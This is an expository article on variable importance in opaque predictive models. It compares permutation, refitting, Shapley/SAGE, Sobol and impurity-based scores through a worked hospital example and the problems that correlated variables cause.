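# Variable importance in opaque predictive models: global, local and subgroup measures

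## What it means for a variable to be important to a model

Variable importance scores measure how much each input of a predictive model matters. A predictive model is a rule that takes the recorded facts about a case and returns a prediction. For example, a lender's model might turn an applicant's income and debts into a probability of repayment. Each input is a variable, also called a "predictor" or "feature". Analysts fit the model by adjusting it until its predictions come close to the known outcomes of past cases.

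Loss measures how close a prediction is to the actual outcome, and it grows as the prediction gets worse. Under squared error, a prediction that misses by 3 has a loss of 9. A model's risk is its average loss over the whole population of cases, and many importance scores are differences between two risks.

Anyone can see what each variable does in a short formula, but not in an opaque model. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, says a model can be opaque because it is too complicated for any human to comprehend or because its owner keeps it secret. COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting re-arrest in the US justice system, takes more than 130 factors and is secret, so Mase, Owen and Seiler (2023), in *Variable importance without impossible data*, had to study it from its predictions alone. Rudin would rather see such models replaced,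 and points to a three-rule model that uses only age and past crimes and predicts about as well as COMPAS. Hama, Mase and Owen (2023), in *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data*, acknowledge that debate but argue that it makes sense to try to interpret hard-to-read models because they are already widely used.

People want importance scores for different reasons. Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about fifty people at some thirty organisations for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019). One data scientist had 60 variables and wondered whether five would be enough. Others wanted to know whether the variables that were drifting over time were also the ones that affected the model's output. Financial firms had internal audits to pass, and one company needed to give customers reasons for its underwriting decisions. Importance scores were the most common kind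 of explanation in use, though their readers were mostly the engineers who built the models.

Scientists also fit accurate models to learn about the process that produced the data, using the model only as a stand-in for that process. An engineer looking for a bug needs to know what the model does, even when it is wrong, but a doctor who wonders whether a biomarker carries information about a disease may have no interest in the model itself.

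### Comparing the model with and without the variable

Most of the measures in wide use rest on one idea: take the variable away and see what changes. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, found it at the bottom of 26 existing methods, some of them their own. They trace it to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which looks for a cause by comparing two situations that are alike except in one respect. For a score that concerns accuracy, the comparison is

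importance of a variable = average loss without it − average loss with it.

Many importance measures compare a model's performance or predictions with and without a variable, but a fitted model needs a value for every variable, so an analyst can't simply leave a patient's age blank. The analyst can fill in a fixed default, draw replacement values from other patients and average the results, or train a new model that never had the variable. Permutation importance shuffles the variable's values between cases, refitting importance retrains the model, and Shapley values average the comparison over many combinations of the other variables. The choices that define a method can be made separately, and Covert and colleagues recombined them to build and test more than 60 new methods.

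Some measures, such as the size of a coefficient in a linear regression or the slope of the prediction at a single point, do not remove anything. Even the slope is a comparison of predictions before and after a very small change in the variable.

### A hospital with two formulas

A hypothetical hospital uses a model to give each patient a severity score. Eighty per cent of the patients are on an ordinary ward and 20% are in intensive care. The model has three variables: age, a blood biomarker and the patient's unit.

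- On the ward, score = 2 × age.
- In intensive care, score = 4 × biomarker.

Age and biomarker are standardised, so 0 is the hospital's average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. All three variables are independent, so knowing a patient's unit doesn't help predict their age or biomarker. The outcome the hospital later records equals the score plus random noise with variance 1.

This example is simpler than any real hospital. The model is as accurate as any model could be and no variable is correlated with another, so if two measures of importance disagree, neither a bad fit nor correlation can be the reason. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) uses a model with the same structure, in which the sign of one variable determines which two of the others enter the prediction.

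On the ward, age matters most to the model, because changing the biomarker would not change a ward patient's score. In intensive care, the biomarker matters most, because changing age would not change the score there. Across the whole hospital, age affects the scores of four patients in five, while the biomarker affects few patients but changes each score twice as much. Which variable matters more overall depends on how heavily one weights a large change against several small ones. Squared error gives large changes more weight than a plain average of the sizes of the changes does.

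The unit has no coefficient of its own. Knowing only the unit doesn't help predict the outcome, because the best guess is zero both on the ward and in intensive care. But someone who knows a patient's age and biomarker still needs the unit to tell which formula to apply. This is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one variable depends on the value of another. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example, equivalent to tossing two fair coins and setting the outcome to 1 when exactly one lands heads. Neither coin alone helps predict the outcome, but together they determine it.

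### Whose importance, and importance to what

Global importance is how much a variable matters across a whole population of cases. In the hospital, that population includes both ward and intensive-care patients, in their actual proportions.

Local importance is how much a variable matters to the prediction for one case. Most people would expect the biomarker's local importance to be zero for a particular 85-year-old on the ward, however large its global importance is.

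Subgroup importance, or regional importance, lies between global and local importance. An analyst computes it only over cases that share some characteristic, such as being on the ward, or that lie in one region of the data. Amoukou and Brunel look for groups in which each variable's importance is about the same from case to case, so that the group's score can represent every member.

Measures of importance also differ in what the variable is important to. Descriptive importance, which some statisticians call extrinsic, is how much a particular fitted model relies on the variable. Inferential importance, which they call intrinsic, is how much the variable adds to the best possible prediction in the population. *Bridging extrinsic and intrinsic variable importance* (2026) defines intrinsic importance as the risk of the best predictor without the variable minus the risk of the best predictor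 with it. *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance* (2020) argues that the definition should not depend on any particular algorithm.

If the hospital replaced its model with a cheaper one that ignores the biomarker, the biomarker's descriptive importance would drop to zero. Its inferential importance would not change, because the patients would be the same. A model can also rely on a variable that is worthless for predicting the outcome. Ewald and colleagues construct a model with two identical variables that are unrelated to the outcome. The model subtracts one from the other, so it always predicts zero. Shuffling one copy raises the model's average squared error from 1 to 3.

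Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026), in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, distinguish both from the estimate an analyst computes from a finite sample. This estimate can differ from the population importance because the fitted model differs from the best one, or because the evaluation sample is small. A confidence interval is one way to express that uncertainty.

### What an analyst has to fix first

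Two people can report the importance of a variable and mean different things. In an example from Ewald and colleagues, a data scientist fits a model to 731 days of bicycle rentals, and it accounts for about 90% of the variance in test data. She then computes permutation importance and refitting importance, and the two methods rank temperature, season, humidity and the passage of time in different orders. Her calculations are correct, but the methods measure different things, and she had not decided which she wanted to measure.

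Five choices give a score its meaning.

1. The target. Mase and colleagues separate three senses of importance: changing a variable may change the outcome itself, dropping it may make predictions less accurate, or changing it may move the prediction. Only the first is about causes. A clerk who types in a lower biomarker value will lower an intensive-care patient's score and cure nobody. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, recall the case of scurvy, where citrus predicted health among sailors but boiled citrus juice did not protect them, because boiling degrades the vitamin C that did the work. An analyst interested only in prediction still has to say whether the variable is to be judged alone or on top of the others. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen recommend the first for screening a cheap measurement that might have to serve by itself, and the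 second for deciding whether to pay for an additional one.

2. The quantity explained, which is usually the prediction or the loss. Why a patient scored 6 is a question about a prediction. Whether the hospital could stop running the blood test is a question about loss. A model that has fitted itself to noise may have variables that move its predictions a great deal and improve them not at all.

3. The way of removing the variable. If the analyst enters "ward" as every patient's unit, ward patients keep their scores and intensive-care patients get the wrong formula. If the analyst shuffles the units, some patients of each kind get the wrong formula. A retrained model without the unit would blend the two formulas and be somewhat wrong about nearly everyone. The analyst must also decide whether to remove the variable alone or in combination with others.

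4. The reference population, meaning the cases that supply the replacement values or with which a case is compared. A ward patient of exactly average age scores zero. Compared with the average patient on the ward, there is nothing to explain. Compared with the oldest patients there, age is the entire reason that the score is low.

5. The model. A score may describe one fitted model, the best possible predictor, or a whole set of models that predict about equally well.

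The last two choices also matter in real hospitals. *Mortality prediction of patients in intensive care units using machine learning algorithms* compares the top predictors of death in three groups of patients. With one type of model, age was among the top predictors in two of the groups, but in the third, the highest serum glucose reading and a positive blood culture ranked first. With a different type of model and a different score, the absence of a ventilator ranked near the top for that third group, and the blood culture was no longer in the top three. A clinician who saw only one of these lists could easily mistake it for a general fact about intensive care.

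### Why statisticians say there is no ground truth

Researchers can compare prediction methods by measuring their loss on held-out outcomes. Mase and colleagues argue that no such test can show which definition of importance is right, because there is no agreed list of true importances to score against. Hama and colleagues explain that importance methods typically differ in how they define importance, and seldom in how they estimate an agreed definition.

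Anyone with access to a model can find out exactly how a patient's score would change if the patient were ten years older by running the model again. Explaining why the score is high is harder, because it requires dividing responsibility among several variables, any of which might have made the difference. Mase and colleagues compare this to explaining why a candidate lost an election by 10,000 votes. If one issue cost her 11,000 votes, it looks like the reason she lost. But if ten issues each cost her more than 10,000, the case for blaming the first is much weaker, even though it still cost her 11,000.

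Researchers also want incompatible things from an importance score. Zhu and Apley hold that a variable absent from the model must score zero, because they aim to describe the fitted function. Mase and colleagues want a method that can give such a variable a nonzero score, because the predictions of a model that leaves out race may still vary with race through correlated variables. Researchers disagree about redundant variables too. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) proposes as a minimal requirement that a variable count as important only if the model performs worse without it. Under that rule, a variable that duplicates another can lose its importance, which Zhu and Apley regard as a defect. Both sides admit that there is room for judgement, and neither has made a mathematical mistake.

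*Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance* (2022) shows that requiring the definitions to agree even in an easy case forces every variable's score to zero. The requirement is that when a model's predictions match the data exactly, a variable's importance to the model must equal its importance in the data.

Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, describe the competing notions of importance as different scientific questions rather than rival estimates of one quantity. Each question can have a right answer. *Position* (2026) finds no formal gold standard for this kind of explanation and recommends that researchers specify what they are explaining and to whom, so that others can test the method against a stated aim. Even then, "ground truth" can mean either the process that generated the data or the behaviour of the model, as *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the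 Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) points out. The two can differ because a model may have learned the process wrongly.

Yasenov and Adams-Cohen show that fixing a definition of importance makes it possible to check a method's results. They simulate data from processes they wrote themselves, so they know the correct importance under each of four definitions and can compare the methods with it. In one small example, the outcome is the product of two independent variables plus noise, and a third variable is an imperfect copy of the first. None of the three is important when judged alone, but the two originals are important when each variable is judged by what it adds to the others. Shapley values also give the copy some credit because it helps when the second variable is known and the first is not, and this credit is correct under the Shapley definition.

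## Measuring importance over a whole population

Analysts usually measure global importance with permutation importance, refitting importance or Shapley values. The hospital example is small enough that a reader can compute all three by hand.

The severity score has a variance of 4 on the ward, where it is twice the age, and 16 in intensive care, where it is four times the biomarker. The average score is zero in both places, so the variance across the hospital is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 16 = 6.4. Predicting zero for everyone, without any information about the patients, would give an average squared error of 7.4, because the noise adds 1. The model's average squared error is 1, so the three variables together reduce the loss by 6.4.

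### Permutation importance

The procedure comes from Breiman's *Random Forests* (2001), which introduced a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts cases into groups by a series of splits, such as "age above 60", and predicts from the past cases in the same group. Analysts now use permutation importance with any kind of model:

1. Compute the model's average loss on a set of cases with known outcomes.
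2. Shuffle one variable's values between the cases and leave everything else alone.
3. Run the same model on the altered cases and compute the average loss again.
4. Subtract the first loss from the second. Repeat the shuffle several times and average the results, since any single shuffle is partly luck.

As a formula,

permutation importance of variable j = E[L(Y, f(X′ⱼ, X₋ⱼ))] − E[L(Y, f(X))].

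Here f is the fitted model, L is the loss, Y is the outcome and X is the full set of variables. X₋ⱼ is every variable except j, X′ⱼ is a value of variable j from a randomly chosen case, and E is the average over the population.

In the hospital, the three calculations run as follows.

- Age. A ward patient's prediction is now twice a stranger's age. Two independent values with variance 1 have an average squared difference of 2, so the squared error on the ward rises by 4 × 2 = 8. Nothing changes in intensive care. The score is 0.8 × 8 = 6.4.
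- Biomarker. The squared error in intensive care rises by 16 × 2 = 32, and nothing changes on the ward. The score is 0.2 × 32 = 6.4.
- Unit. A ward patient has a 20% chance of receiving the label "intensive care", which affects 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of all patients. Another 16% are intensive-care patients who receive the label "ward". For these 32%, the model uses the wrong formula, and the average squared difference between 2 × age and 4 × biomarker is 4 + 16 = 20. The score is 0.32 × 20 = 6.4.

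Each score happens to equal the whole reduction in loss that the three variables produce together, but this does not mean that each variable accounts for all of it. Permutation scores have no fixed total, and here they add up to 19.2.

Breiman tried the procedure on the voting records of 435 members of the US Congress, with 16 votes as the variables and party as the outcome. Shuffling one of the votes tripled the error rate. A forest that used only that vote had an error rate of 4.3%, about the same as a forest with all 16. In a second data set, on diabetes, the scores were less helpful for choosing variables. Variable 2 ranked first and variable 8 second, but adding variable 8 to a forest using variable 2 lowered the error only from 29.7% to 29.4%. Adding variable 6 instead, which ranked third, lowered it to 26.4%. Breiman attributed the small gain from variable 8 to its carrying some of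 the same information as variable 2.

### Refitting importance

The diabetes check amounts to a different procedure: train the model with and without the variable and compare the two. Lei and colleagues (2016), in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression*, named it leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO. They split the data in two and train both models on the first half. On the second half, they record for each case how much larger the error is without the variable, and then take the mean or the median of these differences. In general,

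refitting importance of variable j = E[L(Y, f₋ⱼ(X₋ⱼ))] − E[L(Y, f(X))],

where f₋ⱼ is the model trained without variable j.

Suppose the hospital retrains its model each time and always obtains the best possible predictor.

- Without age, the best guess for a ward patient is zero, which adds 4 to the squared error there. The score is 0.8 × 4 = 3.2.
- Without the biomarker, the best guess for an intensive-care patient is zero, which adds 16. The score is 0.2 × 16 = 3.2.
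- Without the unit, the best guess blends the two formulas in proportion to the number of patients: 0.8 × 2 × age + 0.2 × 4 × biomarker, or 1.6 × age + 0.8 × biomarker. This adds 0.8 to the squared error on the ward and 12.8 in intensive care. The score is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 12.8 = 3.2.

So the three variables tie again, at half the permutation score. The tie depends on using squared error. Lei and colleagues use absolute error instead. If age, the biomarker and the noise all follow normal distributions, refitting importance under absolute error is about 0.79 for age and 0.50 for the biomarker. Absolute error gives the few large errors in intensive care less weight than squared error does, so they no longer match the many smaller errors on the ward.

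### Why the permutation scores are twice as large

A model retrained without age predicts the average for a ward patient, so its extra error comes only from how far that patient is from the average. When the analyst shuffles age, the model bases its prediction on another patient's age. That other patient also differs from the average, so the extra error has two independent sources with the same variance.

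Gregorutti and colleagues (2013), in *Correlation and variable importance in random forests*, proved that permutation importance is twice the variance of a variable's own contribution when the model adds up a separate contribution from each variable. The hospital's model doesn't do this, because the unit determines which formula applies. Bénard, Da Veiga and Scornet (2021), in *MDA for random forests*, showed that the factor of two also holds with interactions if the variables are independent.

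An analyst can reduce the extra error by drawing several replacement values for each case and averaging the model's predictions before computing the loss. A theorem in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* implies that with K draws the score is (1 + 1/K) times the refitting score. In the hospital example, one draw gives 6.4, ten draws give 3.52, and the score approaches the refitting score of 3.2 as K grows. The usual practice of averaging the losses from several shuffles makes the estimate steadier but leaves it at 6.4.

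The factor of two does not affect how variables rank, but it matters when comparing scores from different software. Bénard and colleagues read the code of four popular random-forest packages and found three different definitions of permutation importance. One package shuffles separately for each tree and averages the trees' predictions before computing the error, so with many trees and independent variables its scores lack the factor of two. Another divides each score by its standard deviation. Bénard and colleagues consider this questionable, because a variable with no influence has a standard deviation close to zero and could get a high score.

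Researchers disagree about whether permutation and refitting scores are comparable. Molnar, whose view *A Principled Approach* quotes, holds that refitting scores describe the learning algorithm and several models, while permutation scores describe the one model at hand. *A Principled Approach* replies that under squared error, both can estimate the same property of the population. This is mathematically correct when the models are the best possible and the replacement values preserve the relations between variables. Molnar's point still matters for a poor model, which may rely heavily on a variable even though a version retrained without it would predict almost as well.

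### Shapley shares of predictive performance

Both procedures remove one variable while all the others stay in place. In the hospital example, this hides the fact that age is somewhat useful by itself, while the unit is useless without the other two variables. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) introduces SAGE (Shapley additive global importance), a method that takes every combination of variables into account.

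Each set S of variables first gets a value v(S), which is the amount by which the loss falls when the model can use only the variables in S, compared with predicting the average for everyone. To predict without the other variables, SAGE averages the full model's predictions over the values those variables might take. For the best possible model under squared error, v(S) is the variance in the outcome that S explains.

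| Variables known | Best prediction | v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Age | 1.6 × age | 2.56 |
| Biomarker | 0.8 × biomarker | 0.64 |
| Unit | 0 | 0 |
| Age, biomarker | 1.6 × age + 0.8 × biomarker | 3.2 |
| Age, unit | 2 × age on the ward, otherwise 0 | 3.2 |
| Biomarker, unit | 4 × biomarker in intensive care, otherwise 0 | 3.2 |
| All three | The full model | 6.4 |

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the players. Here the players are variables and the proceeds are the reduction in loss. Imagine the variables arriving one at a time, each credited with the increase in v at its arrival. A variable's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders of arrival. With d variables,

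φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain j, and |S| is the number of variables in S. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the variables in S arrive before j. The second is what j then adds.

Three variables can arrive in six orders.

| Order of arrival | Credit to age | Credit to biomarker | Credit to unit |
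|---|---|---|---|
| Age, biomarker, unit | 2.56 | 0.64 | 3.2 |
| Age, unit, biomarker | 2.56 | 3.2 | 0.64 |
| Biomarker, age, unit | 2.56 | 0.64 | 3.2 |
| Biomarker, unit, age | 3.2 | 0.64 | 2.56 |
| Unit, age, biomarker | 3.2 | 3.2 | 0 |
| Unit, biomarker, age | 3.2 | 3.2 | 0 |
| Average | 2.88 | 1.92 | 1.6 |

The averages add up to 6.4, as every row does.

Shapley's rule is the only one that satisfies four conditions, or axioms:

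- Efficiency: the shares add up to the value of the full set of variables.
- Symmetry: two variables that add the same amount to every set receive equal shares.
- Dummy: a variable that adds nothing to any set receives zero.
- Linearity: if the value is a sum of two values, each variable's share is the sum of its shares of the two.

Because Shapley values are linear, a feature's SAGE score equals the average of its Shapley values for the loss on each case in the population. SHAP, a family of methods for explaining single predictions, also uses Shapley values.

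### Interactions and the broken tie

Researchers who study computer simulations have a related way to measure importance, which explains why the Shapley shares differ when the other scores tie. They vary a simulation's inputs and divide the variance of its output into parts. When the inputs are independent, some parts belong to one variable and others to an interaction between several. The hospital's 6.4 has four parts:

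- 2.56 belongs to age alone.
- 0.64 belongs to the biomarker alone.
- 0.64 belongs to the interaction between age and unit.
- 2.56 belongs to the interaction between biomarker and unit.

A variable's first-order Sobol index counts only the variance due to that variable alone, while its total Sobol index also counts every interaction that involves it. Researchers usually divide both by the total variance. Before that division, the first-order indices are 2.56 for age, 0.64 for the biomarker and 0 for the unit. The total indices are 3.2 for each, the same as the refitting scores. Cho and Joseph (2026) note in *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* that, under squared error, refitting importance equals the total Sobol index before division.

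Total indices count each interaction once for every variable involved, so the hospital's indices add up to 9.6 when there is only 6.4 to explain. Cho and Joseph explain that when variables are independent, the Shapley rule splits each interaction equally among the variables involved. Age gets 2.56 + 0.32 = 2.88, the biomarker gets 0.64 + 1.28 = 1.92, and the unit gets 0.32 + 1.28 = 1.6. The unit gets the least because everything it contributes is shared with another variable.

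The Shapley order would be a poor guide if the hospital had to drop one variable, because dropping any of the three raises the loss by 3.2, even though the unit has the smallest share. The order would be right for choosing a single variable to keep, since age alone explains 2.56, the biomarker 0.64 and the unit nothing. The biomarker's share is 1.92, but adding or dropping the biomarker always changes the loss by either 0.64 or 3.2, whichever other variables are included. *A Principled Approach* reports a similar objection from the statisticians Verdinelli and Wasserman, that the size of a Shapley value does not correspond to any tangible property, such as a percentage of variance explained.

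Zhu and Apley object to applying the efficiency condition to the variance of a model's predictions. They imagine a model that adds two variables with equal coefficients, in data where one is nearly always high when the other is low. The two nearly cancel, so the predictions hardly vary and there is almost no variance to divide between the variables. Both would then score close to zero, although changing either one alone would change the prediction.

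None of these choices matters when the variables are independent and the model adds up their separate contributions. First-order indices, total indices, refitting scores and Shapley shares of explained variance are then all equal, and permutation scores are twice as large. Zhu and Apley therefore recommend comparing main and total effects, because a large gap is a sign of strong interactions. For the hospital's unit, the main effect is 0 and the total effect is 3.2.

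### Impurity scores from tree models

Software for tree models often reports a fourth kind of score, which takes almost no extra computation because it is a by-product of training. Each split in a tree makes the outcomes within the resulting groups more alike, or less "impure". A variable's score is the sum of the reductions in impurity from all the splits on that variable, each weighted by the share of cases that reach the split, averaged over the trees.

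These scores are biased towards variables with many distinct values, as Strobl and colleagues showed in 2007. A tree can split a variable with 100 values in 99 places, but a yes-or-no variable in only one. Even if both variables are noise, the first is more likely to have a split that looks useful by chance, and that split adds to the variable's score because the score is calculated from the training data.

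Interactions also make a variable's impurity score depend on where in the tree its split comes. If a tree for the hospital splits on the unit first, impurity does not fall, because the average score is zero in both groups. If it splits on age first and then on the unit, the second split reduces impurity, because older patients have high scores on the ward and average ones in intensive care. Scornet (2020), in *Trees, forests, and impurity-based variable importance*, points out that a variable's explained variance has an unambiguous meaning when the variables are independent and do not interact. Outside that setting, the impurity score is ill-defined, according to Bénard and colleagues.

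### Why scores should come from test data

A flexible model can learn accidental patterns in its training cases, even from a variable that is pure noise. Shuffling that variable destroys the patterns and raises the loss on the training cases, so the variable appears to matter. New cases don't contain those patterns, so shuffling the variable doesn't raise the loss in the same way. Ewald and colleagues therefore advise computing all loss-based scores on test data that was not used to train the model. They cite an experiment in which random noise looked important on the training data.

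A simulation by Lei and colleagues shows how well a held-out sample can help distinguish relevant variables from irrelevant ones. They generated 200 cases with 500 variables, only five of which affected the outcome. On the first half of the data, a method that selects variables while it fits a linear model kept those five and twelve irrelevant ones. On the second half, the refitting scores were well above zero for the five relevant variables and around zero for the other twelve.

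Holding out data leaves less for training, which can make the model worse. To avoid setting data aside permanently, the analyst can use cross-validation, which splits the data into several parts and uses each in turn as the test set. In a random forest, each tree trains on a random sample of the cases, so the analyst can instead test each tree on the "out-of-bag" cases left out of its sample. Breiman computed his original importance scores this way and needed no separate test set.

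### Choosing a procedure

Permutation importance suits questions about a model already in use, such as which input would harm its predictions most if scrambled. It also needs the least computation of the three, because it requires predictions but no training. Fifty shuffles of each of 12 variables require 600 passes through the test data.

Refitting importance is better for deciding whether to keep collecting a variable, because the retrained model can make the best use of the remaining variables. It requires at least one extra round of training for every variable. Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026), in *xplainfi*, recommend several rounds per variable if training involves randomness. Bénard and colleagues calculate that, for random forests, the computing time grows with the square of the number of variables. They offer a faster method, which keeps the original trees and recomputes their predictions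 as if the splits on the variable were not there.

SAGE is useful when someone wants to divide the model's whole performance among its variables, or expects strong interactions. An exact calculation requires the value of every set of variables, which means 4,096 sets for 12 variables and more than a billion for 30. Covert and colleagues therefore sample random orders for adding the variables and stop when the uncertainty in the scores is a small fraction, such as 1%, of the gap between the highest and lowest scores. With 100 orders and 12 variables, the implementation by Burk and colleagues evaluates 1,201 sets. Computing the same scores by averaging SHAP values over individual cases took Covert and colleagues 100 to 10,000 times as many model evaluations. To reduce computation, their algorithm also draws the missing variables' values independently of the known ones, which makes no difference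 in the hospital example but does when variables are correlated.

Covert and colleagues also tested whether a method's scores, added up over a set of variables, predict how well a model trained on only that set will perform. They trained models on several thousand sets of variables from each of five data sets. SAGE was the best or close to the best on all five, but its advantage over permutation was small. On German credit records, the summed scores from both methods had a correlation of about 0.96 with the models' performance. Refitting scores can be correct for individual variables and still be useless for choosing a set. Their correlation was only 0.26 on the credit records and was negative on images of handwritten digits, where removing any single pixel barely affects a retrained model's performance.

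Another test of SAGE used a bank's marketing data in which every month had been moved forward by one, as might happen through a coding error. The model's accuracy fell, and the SAGE score for the month dropped far below its value on clean data, which pointed to the faulty variable. Comparing scores over time in this way could help a team monitor a model in use.

### Two rankings of the same bicycle data

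The data scientist in Ewald and colleagues' bicycle example has 731 days of data on 12 variables, including temperature, season, wind speed and the day of the week. Her model is a random forest with default settings. On test data, it explains 90% of the variance (R² = 0.90), and its typical error is about 623 rentals a day.

Temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since the start of 2011 are among the top six variables on both her permutation list and her refitting list, but in different orders. Both lists use squared error, but the factor of two can't explain the different orders, because doubling every score would not change the ranking.

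The ranks differ mainly because the bicycle variables overlap, unlike the hospital's. Shuffling temperature can give a January day the temperature of a July day while its season is still recorded as winter. The training data contain no such day, so the forest's prediction may be far off. A forest retrained without temperature avoids this contradiction and can recover much of the missing information from the season and the month. The same variable can therefore have a high permutation score and a low refitting score. Some of the differences in rank may also be due to chance, since two forests trained on the same data differ slightly.

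Ewald and colleagues conclude that a variable with a refitting score above zero contains information about rentals that the other eleven variables do not. This assumes that both forests are close to the best possible predictors. A high permutation score is harder to interpret because it may come from the variable's relation to the other variables rather than any relation to rentals.

The right list depends on her purpose. If the rental company wants to know whether it can stop paying for humidity readings, she needs the refitting scores. If it wants to know which faulty sensor would most harm its existing forecasts, the permutation scores are closer to the answer, since a faulty thermometer could report July temperatures in January. If she wants to keep the forest as it is but avoid impossible days, she can use conditional permutation, which replaces each temperature with one that is plausible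 for the season.

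## Removing a variable that is correlated with others

When the bicycle analyst shuffles temperature, she creates winter days as warm as July. Shuffling one of two correlated variables tends to create such unrealistic combinations, because the shuffled variable keeps its usual values but loses its relation to the other. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model that uses both gender and pregnancy. If an analyst shuffles pregnancy, the model has to make predictions for pregnant men about as often as for pregnant women. Mase and colleagues point out that mixing values from different patients' medical records can produce a patient whose systolic blood pressure is below their diastolic pressure.

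A model is fitted to real cases, so its training does not determine what it should predict for a pregnant man. Two models can make the same predictions for every case in the training data and completely different ones for pregnant men. Statisticians use the term extrapolation for prediction far from the training data.

### How models behave where there are no data

Hooker and Mentch trained random forests on 200 cases with two variables that had a correlation of 0.9, only the first of which affected the outcome. The data contained almost no cases in which one variable was high and the other low, but shuffling one variable's values produced many. A tree groups each of these new cases with training cases that may be high on both variables or low on both. The forest's predictions therefore changed with the second variable, which looked important although it had no effect. With neural networks,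 the problem was instead that predictions varied much more across 100 networks where there was almost no data than near the data.

In a larger simulation, the outcome was a weighted sum of ten variables. The first five had a weight of 1 and the ninth 1.2. When the first two were correlated at 0.9, permutation importance for forests and networks ranked them above the other three variables with the same weight, and often above the ninth. Linear regression still ranked the variables correctly, because it extends the same straight line into regions without data.

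A linear model can lose this protection when it includes products of variables. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, fitted such a model to Boston house prices. It explained about 92% of the variance in test data. Shuffling the share of land zoned for large lots raised the squared error by about 220, although the variance of the prices was only 84. Using plausible replacement values raised the error by only 0.72. The model's SHAP values were also unrealistic. For a house worth $8,800, the property tax rate received a SHAP value equivalent to $448,000, and one of the predictions used to calculate it was a price of about minus one million dollars. A random forest fitted to the same data was much less affected.

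### A variable minus its own copy

In Ewald and colleagues' example with two identical variables, shuffling one of them triples the model's error. The outcome Y and the variable X₁ are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. X₂ is a copy of X₁, and the model predicts X₁ − X₂.

- Before shuffling, the prediction is always 0. The average squared error is the variance of Y, which is 1.
- After shuffling, X₁ is replaced by a stranger's value X₁′, and the error is Y − X₁′ + X₂. These three quantities are independent, so the average squared error is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3.

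The permutation importance of X₁ is 2, although neither variable contains any information about Y. The model always predicts 0, which is the best possible prediction. A model that predicts 10 × (X₁ − X₂) would make the same predictions for every real case, so no amount of data could show which model is better, but the permutation importance of X₁ would be 200.

The score of 2 correctly describes how a recording error in X₁ could affect this model, but it is not evidence that X₁ is related to the outcome.

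Ewald and colleagues also show that ordinary training can produce such a model. They generated 10,000 cases with five variables:

- X₁, X₃ and X₅ are independent.
- X₂ is a nearly exact copy of X₁.
- X₄ is a looser copy of X₃.
- The outcome is X₄ + X₅ + X₄ × X₅, plus a little noise.

A linear model with products of every pair of variables explained 99.7% of the variance in test data, but it had learned the term 0.36X₁ − 0.36X₂, which almost cancels out in real cases. Shuffling X₁ adds about 0.26 (2 × 0.36²) to the squared error through that term alone. Permutation importance therefore marked X₁ and X₂ as relevant. It missed X₃, which helps predict the outcome on its own, presumably because the model relied on X₄ instead.

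Conditional permutation and refitting both identified only X₅ as important, which Ewald and colleagues consider correct. X₄ also adds a little predictive information, because the outcome depends on X₄ itself and X₃ is an imperfect copy of it. But removing X₄ from the best possible predictor would raise the squared error by only about 0.02, compared with about 2 for X₅.

### Conditional permutation

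Conditional permutation compares losses in the same way as ordinary permutation, but draws the replacement for variable j from P(Xⱼ | X₋ⱼ), the distribution of Xⱼ among cases with the same values of the other variables. In the exact-copy example, X₁ can only be replaced by its own value, so its score is 0.

*Conditional variable importance for random forests* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2008) introduced a version for forests. It gives two reasons why forests favour correlated variables: the trees are more likely to choose them for splits, and ordinary shuffling gives them a further advantage. Molnar and colleagues later proposed a version for any model. As *Conditional Feature Importance for Mixed Data* (2022) describes it, the analyst divides the cases into groups within which the variables' distributions are similar, and shuffles only within those groups. For example, a January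 day could receive the temperature of another winter day. The method assumes that the data can be divided in this way.

Borgonovo and colleagues avoid groups:

1. Convert each variable's values to the corresponding points on a normal curve.
2. Predict the variable of interest from the others.
3. Shuffle only the prediction errors, add them back to the predictions, and convert the results to the original scale.

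They prove that the new cases follow the same distribution as the real ones if the variables depend on each other as correlated normal variables do.

Generating plausible replacements requires a second model, of the variables themselves, and that model can also be wrong. Burk and colleagues offer several in their software. One assumes normal distributions and is fast, but it works only for continuous variables. Another, based on adversarial random forests, handles mixtures of continuous and categorical variables but is slower. The choice of method can change the score greatly. For the large-lots variable in Boston, a second method from Borgonovo and colleagues gave a score of 54 where the first gave 0.72, although both aim to produce plausible replacements.

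Conditional permutation also changes what importance means, because it measures only what a variable adds to the others. In the ten-variable simulation, Borgonovo and colleagues calculate that the first variable's correct conditional score falls from 0.167 to 0.033 when its correlation with the second rises from 0 to 0.9. That is below the 0.044 for a variable with half its weight. *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation* reports a similar pattern in fitted forests. When each split was chosen from several candidate variables, ordinary permutation favoured the correlated variables and conditional permutation favoured the uncorrelated ones. Neither method's scores matched the weights used to generate the data.

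Some methods let the analyst choose a point between marginal and conditional importance. Debeer and Strobl (2020), in *Conditional permutation importance revisited*, use a threshold to make the random forest importance score more or less conditional. *Conditional Feature Importance with Generative Modeling Using Adversarial Random Forests* (2025) provides a similar setting for other models.

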